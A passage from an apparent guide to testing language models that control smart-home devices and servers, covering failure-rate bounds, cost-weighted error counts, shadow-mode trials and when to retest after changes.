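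A model that completes 100 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of almost 3%. At that rate, a household that gives one command of the kind tested each day could expect about eleven failures a year. Lowering that upper limit to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if one fails.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same mix of requests, homes and conditions as real use. If a model always picks its most probable token, sending it "lock the front door" 3,000 times counts as only one trial. Three thousand sentences from one template are little better, as Shahriar and Mastoi's test showed with weather requests. They also warn that their intervals describe only their 100 prompts, not the variety of real requests.

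Moving a model to a new home can change its results as much as new wording can. *HomeLoop* (2026) tests models that direct a household robot and smart devices. It compares results in its main simulated house with results on the same tasks in ten other homes, across 174 pairings of a task and a new home. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 passed the tasks corresponding to 105 pairings (60.3%) in the main house, but only 73 pairings (42.0%) in the other homes. More trials in the main house would not have revealed this drop. A scripted program had completed all 174, so the tasks were possible.

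### Counting the harm

Weighting errors by their cost, as in the expected-loss formula, can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose they each handle 1,000 test requests, with these invented results:

| Error | Cost of each | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong lamp | 1 | 30 | 60 |
| False refusal | 1 | 15 | 39 |
| Door unlocked by mistake | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| **Accuracy** | | **95%** | **90%** |
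| **Total cost** | | **545** | **199** |

Model A makes half as many errors as model B but does more than twice the harm. This ranking by harm doesn't depend much on the exact value assigned to an unlocked door. If that value is c, the totals are 45 + 5c for model A and 99 + c for model B, so model B does less harm whenever c is above 13.5.

The count of unlocked doors is the least reliable part of the comparison. If the two models were equally prone to this error, six cases would split five to one or more unevenly about 22% of the time. Weighting errors by severity makes the ranking depend on the rarest errors, which the test measures least accurately. The developer should therefore include many more door requests than a household would make, calculate their error rate separately, and then weight it by how often people make such requests.

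### A trial with nothing connected

Written tests leave out cases that nobody thought of. Before connecting the model to the devices, a developer can have it process real requests while the program only logs its calls, which is often called shadow mode. At the small company, employees would keep sending their requests to the administrator. The model would get the same messages, along with the current state of the servers, and write its calls. The program would run every check but not execute the calls. The log would record the prompt, the call, the result of each check and what the administrator did.

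Afterwards, somebody compares the model's proposals with what the administrator did. If the administrator restarted web-2 and the model proposed web-1, the model was probably wrong, but some disagreements will turn out to be the administrator's mistake. The proposals have to be hidden from the administrator until the comparison, or they may influence the administrator's decisions. This kind of trial is established in medicine. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at a children's hospital, where for six months a program predicted the length of 1,052 stays and stored the predictions where doctors couldn't see them.

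Live requests can expose a fault quickly. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a shadow trial of a program that looks for invented content in an AI agent's output. On its first run, the program raised a false alarm over star ratings, which are legitimately repetitive. After the repair, it ran for 26 days without an alarm. By the 3/n rule, false alarms could still occur on up to about one day in nine.

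A household trial has the same limit. At 20 commands a day, a month-long trial covers 600 commands. If none goes wrong, the upper bound on the overall error rate is 0.5%. If only one command a day concerns the door, the upper bound for door commands is 10%. A trial in June also doesn't test how the model behaves in frost.

Tasks with several steps are hard to test this way. If the model proposes restarting web-1 and the program doesn't do it, the server's state doesn't change, so testers can't see whether the model would wait before restarting web-2. The program can safely run calls that only read information, but testing the rest of the sequence requires a simulator or spare machines.

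*Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends following a silent trial of an AI agent in a pathology laboratory with a pilot that has limited permissions, human approval and a tested fallback. In a home, the model could start by controlling the lamps and proposing lock commands for the user to approve, while the wall switches and keys still work.

### When to test again

A result applies to the version that the developer tested. These changes call for another run:

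| Change | What may go wrong | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Compression of the model | It writes broken calls or invents results | Everything, on the hardware that will run it |
| A changed prompt | It refuses, asks or formats calls differently | Everything, with refusals counted separately |
| A new device | A request that fitted one device now fits two | Requests for similar devices and for the same room |
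| A renamed tool | It keeps writing the old name or picks a neighbour | Requests for that tool and for the ones most like it |

Changes to permissions or to the software around the model also belong on the list. Repeating an automatic test of 3,000 requests takes 25 minutes on hardware that handles each request in half a second, but 50 hours on a device that needs a minute for each. On slow devices, it makes sense to keep a shorter set of the most dangerous requests for testing small changes.

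A home changes after the test, even without an update. *DomusMind*, by Xu, Wan and Xue, simulates homes where people's preferences shift and tools become less reliable. In these simulations, giving the agent full knowledge of the user's preferences didn't make up for failing tools. A program therefore has to keep recording failed calls after launch, since a lock with a low battery can fail however well the model understands the request.
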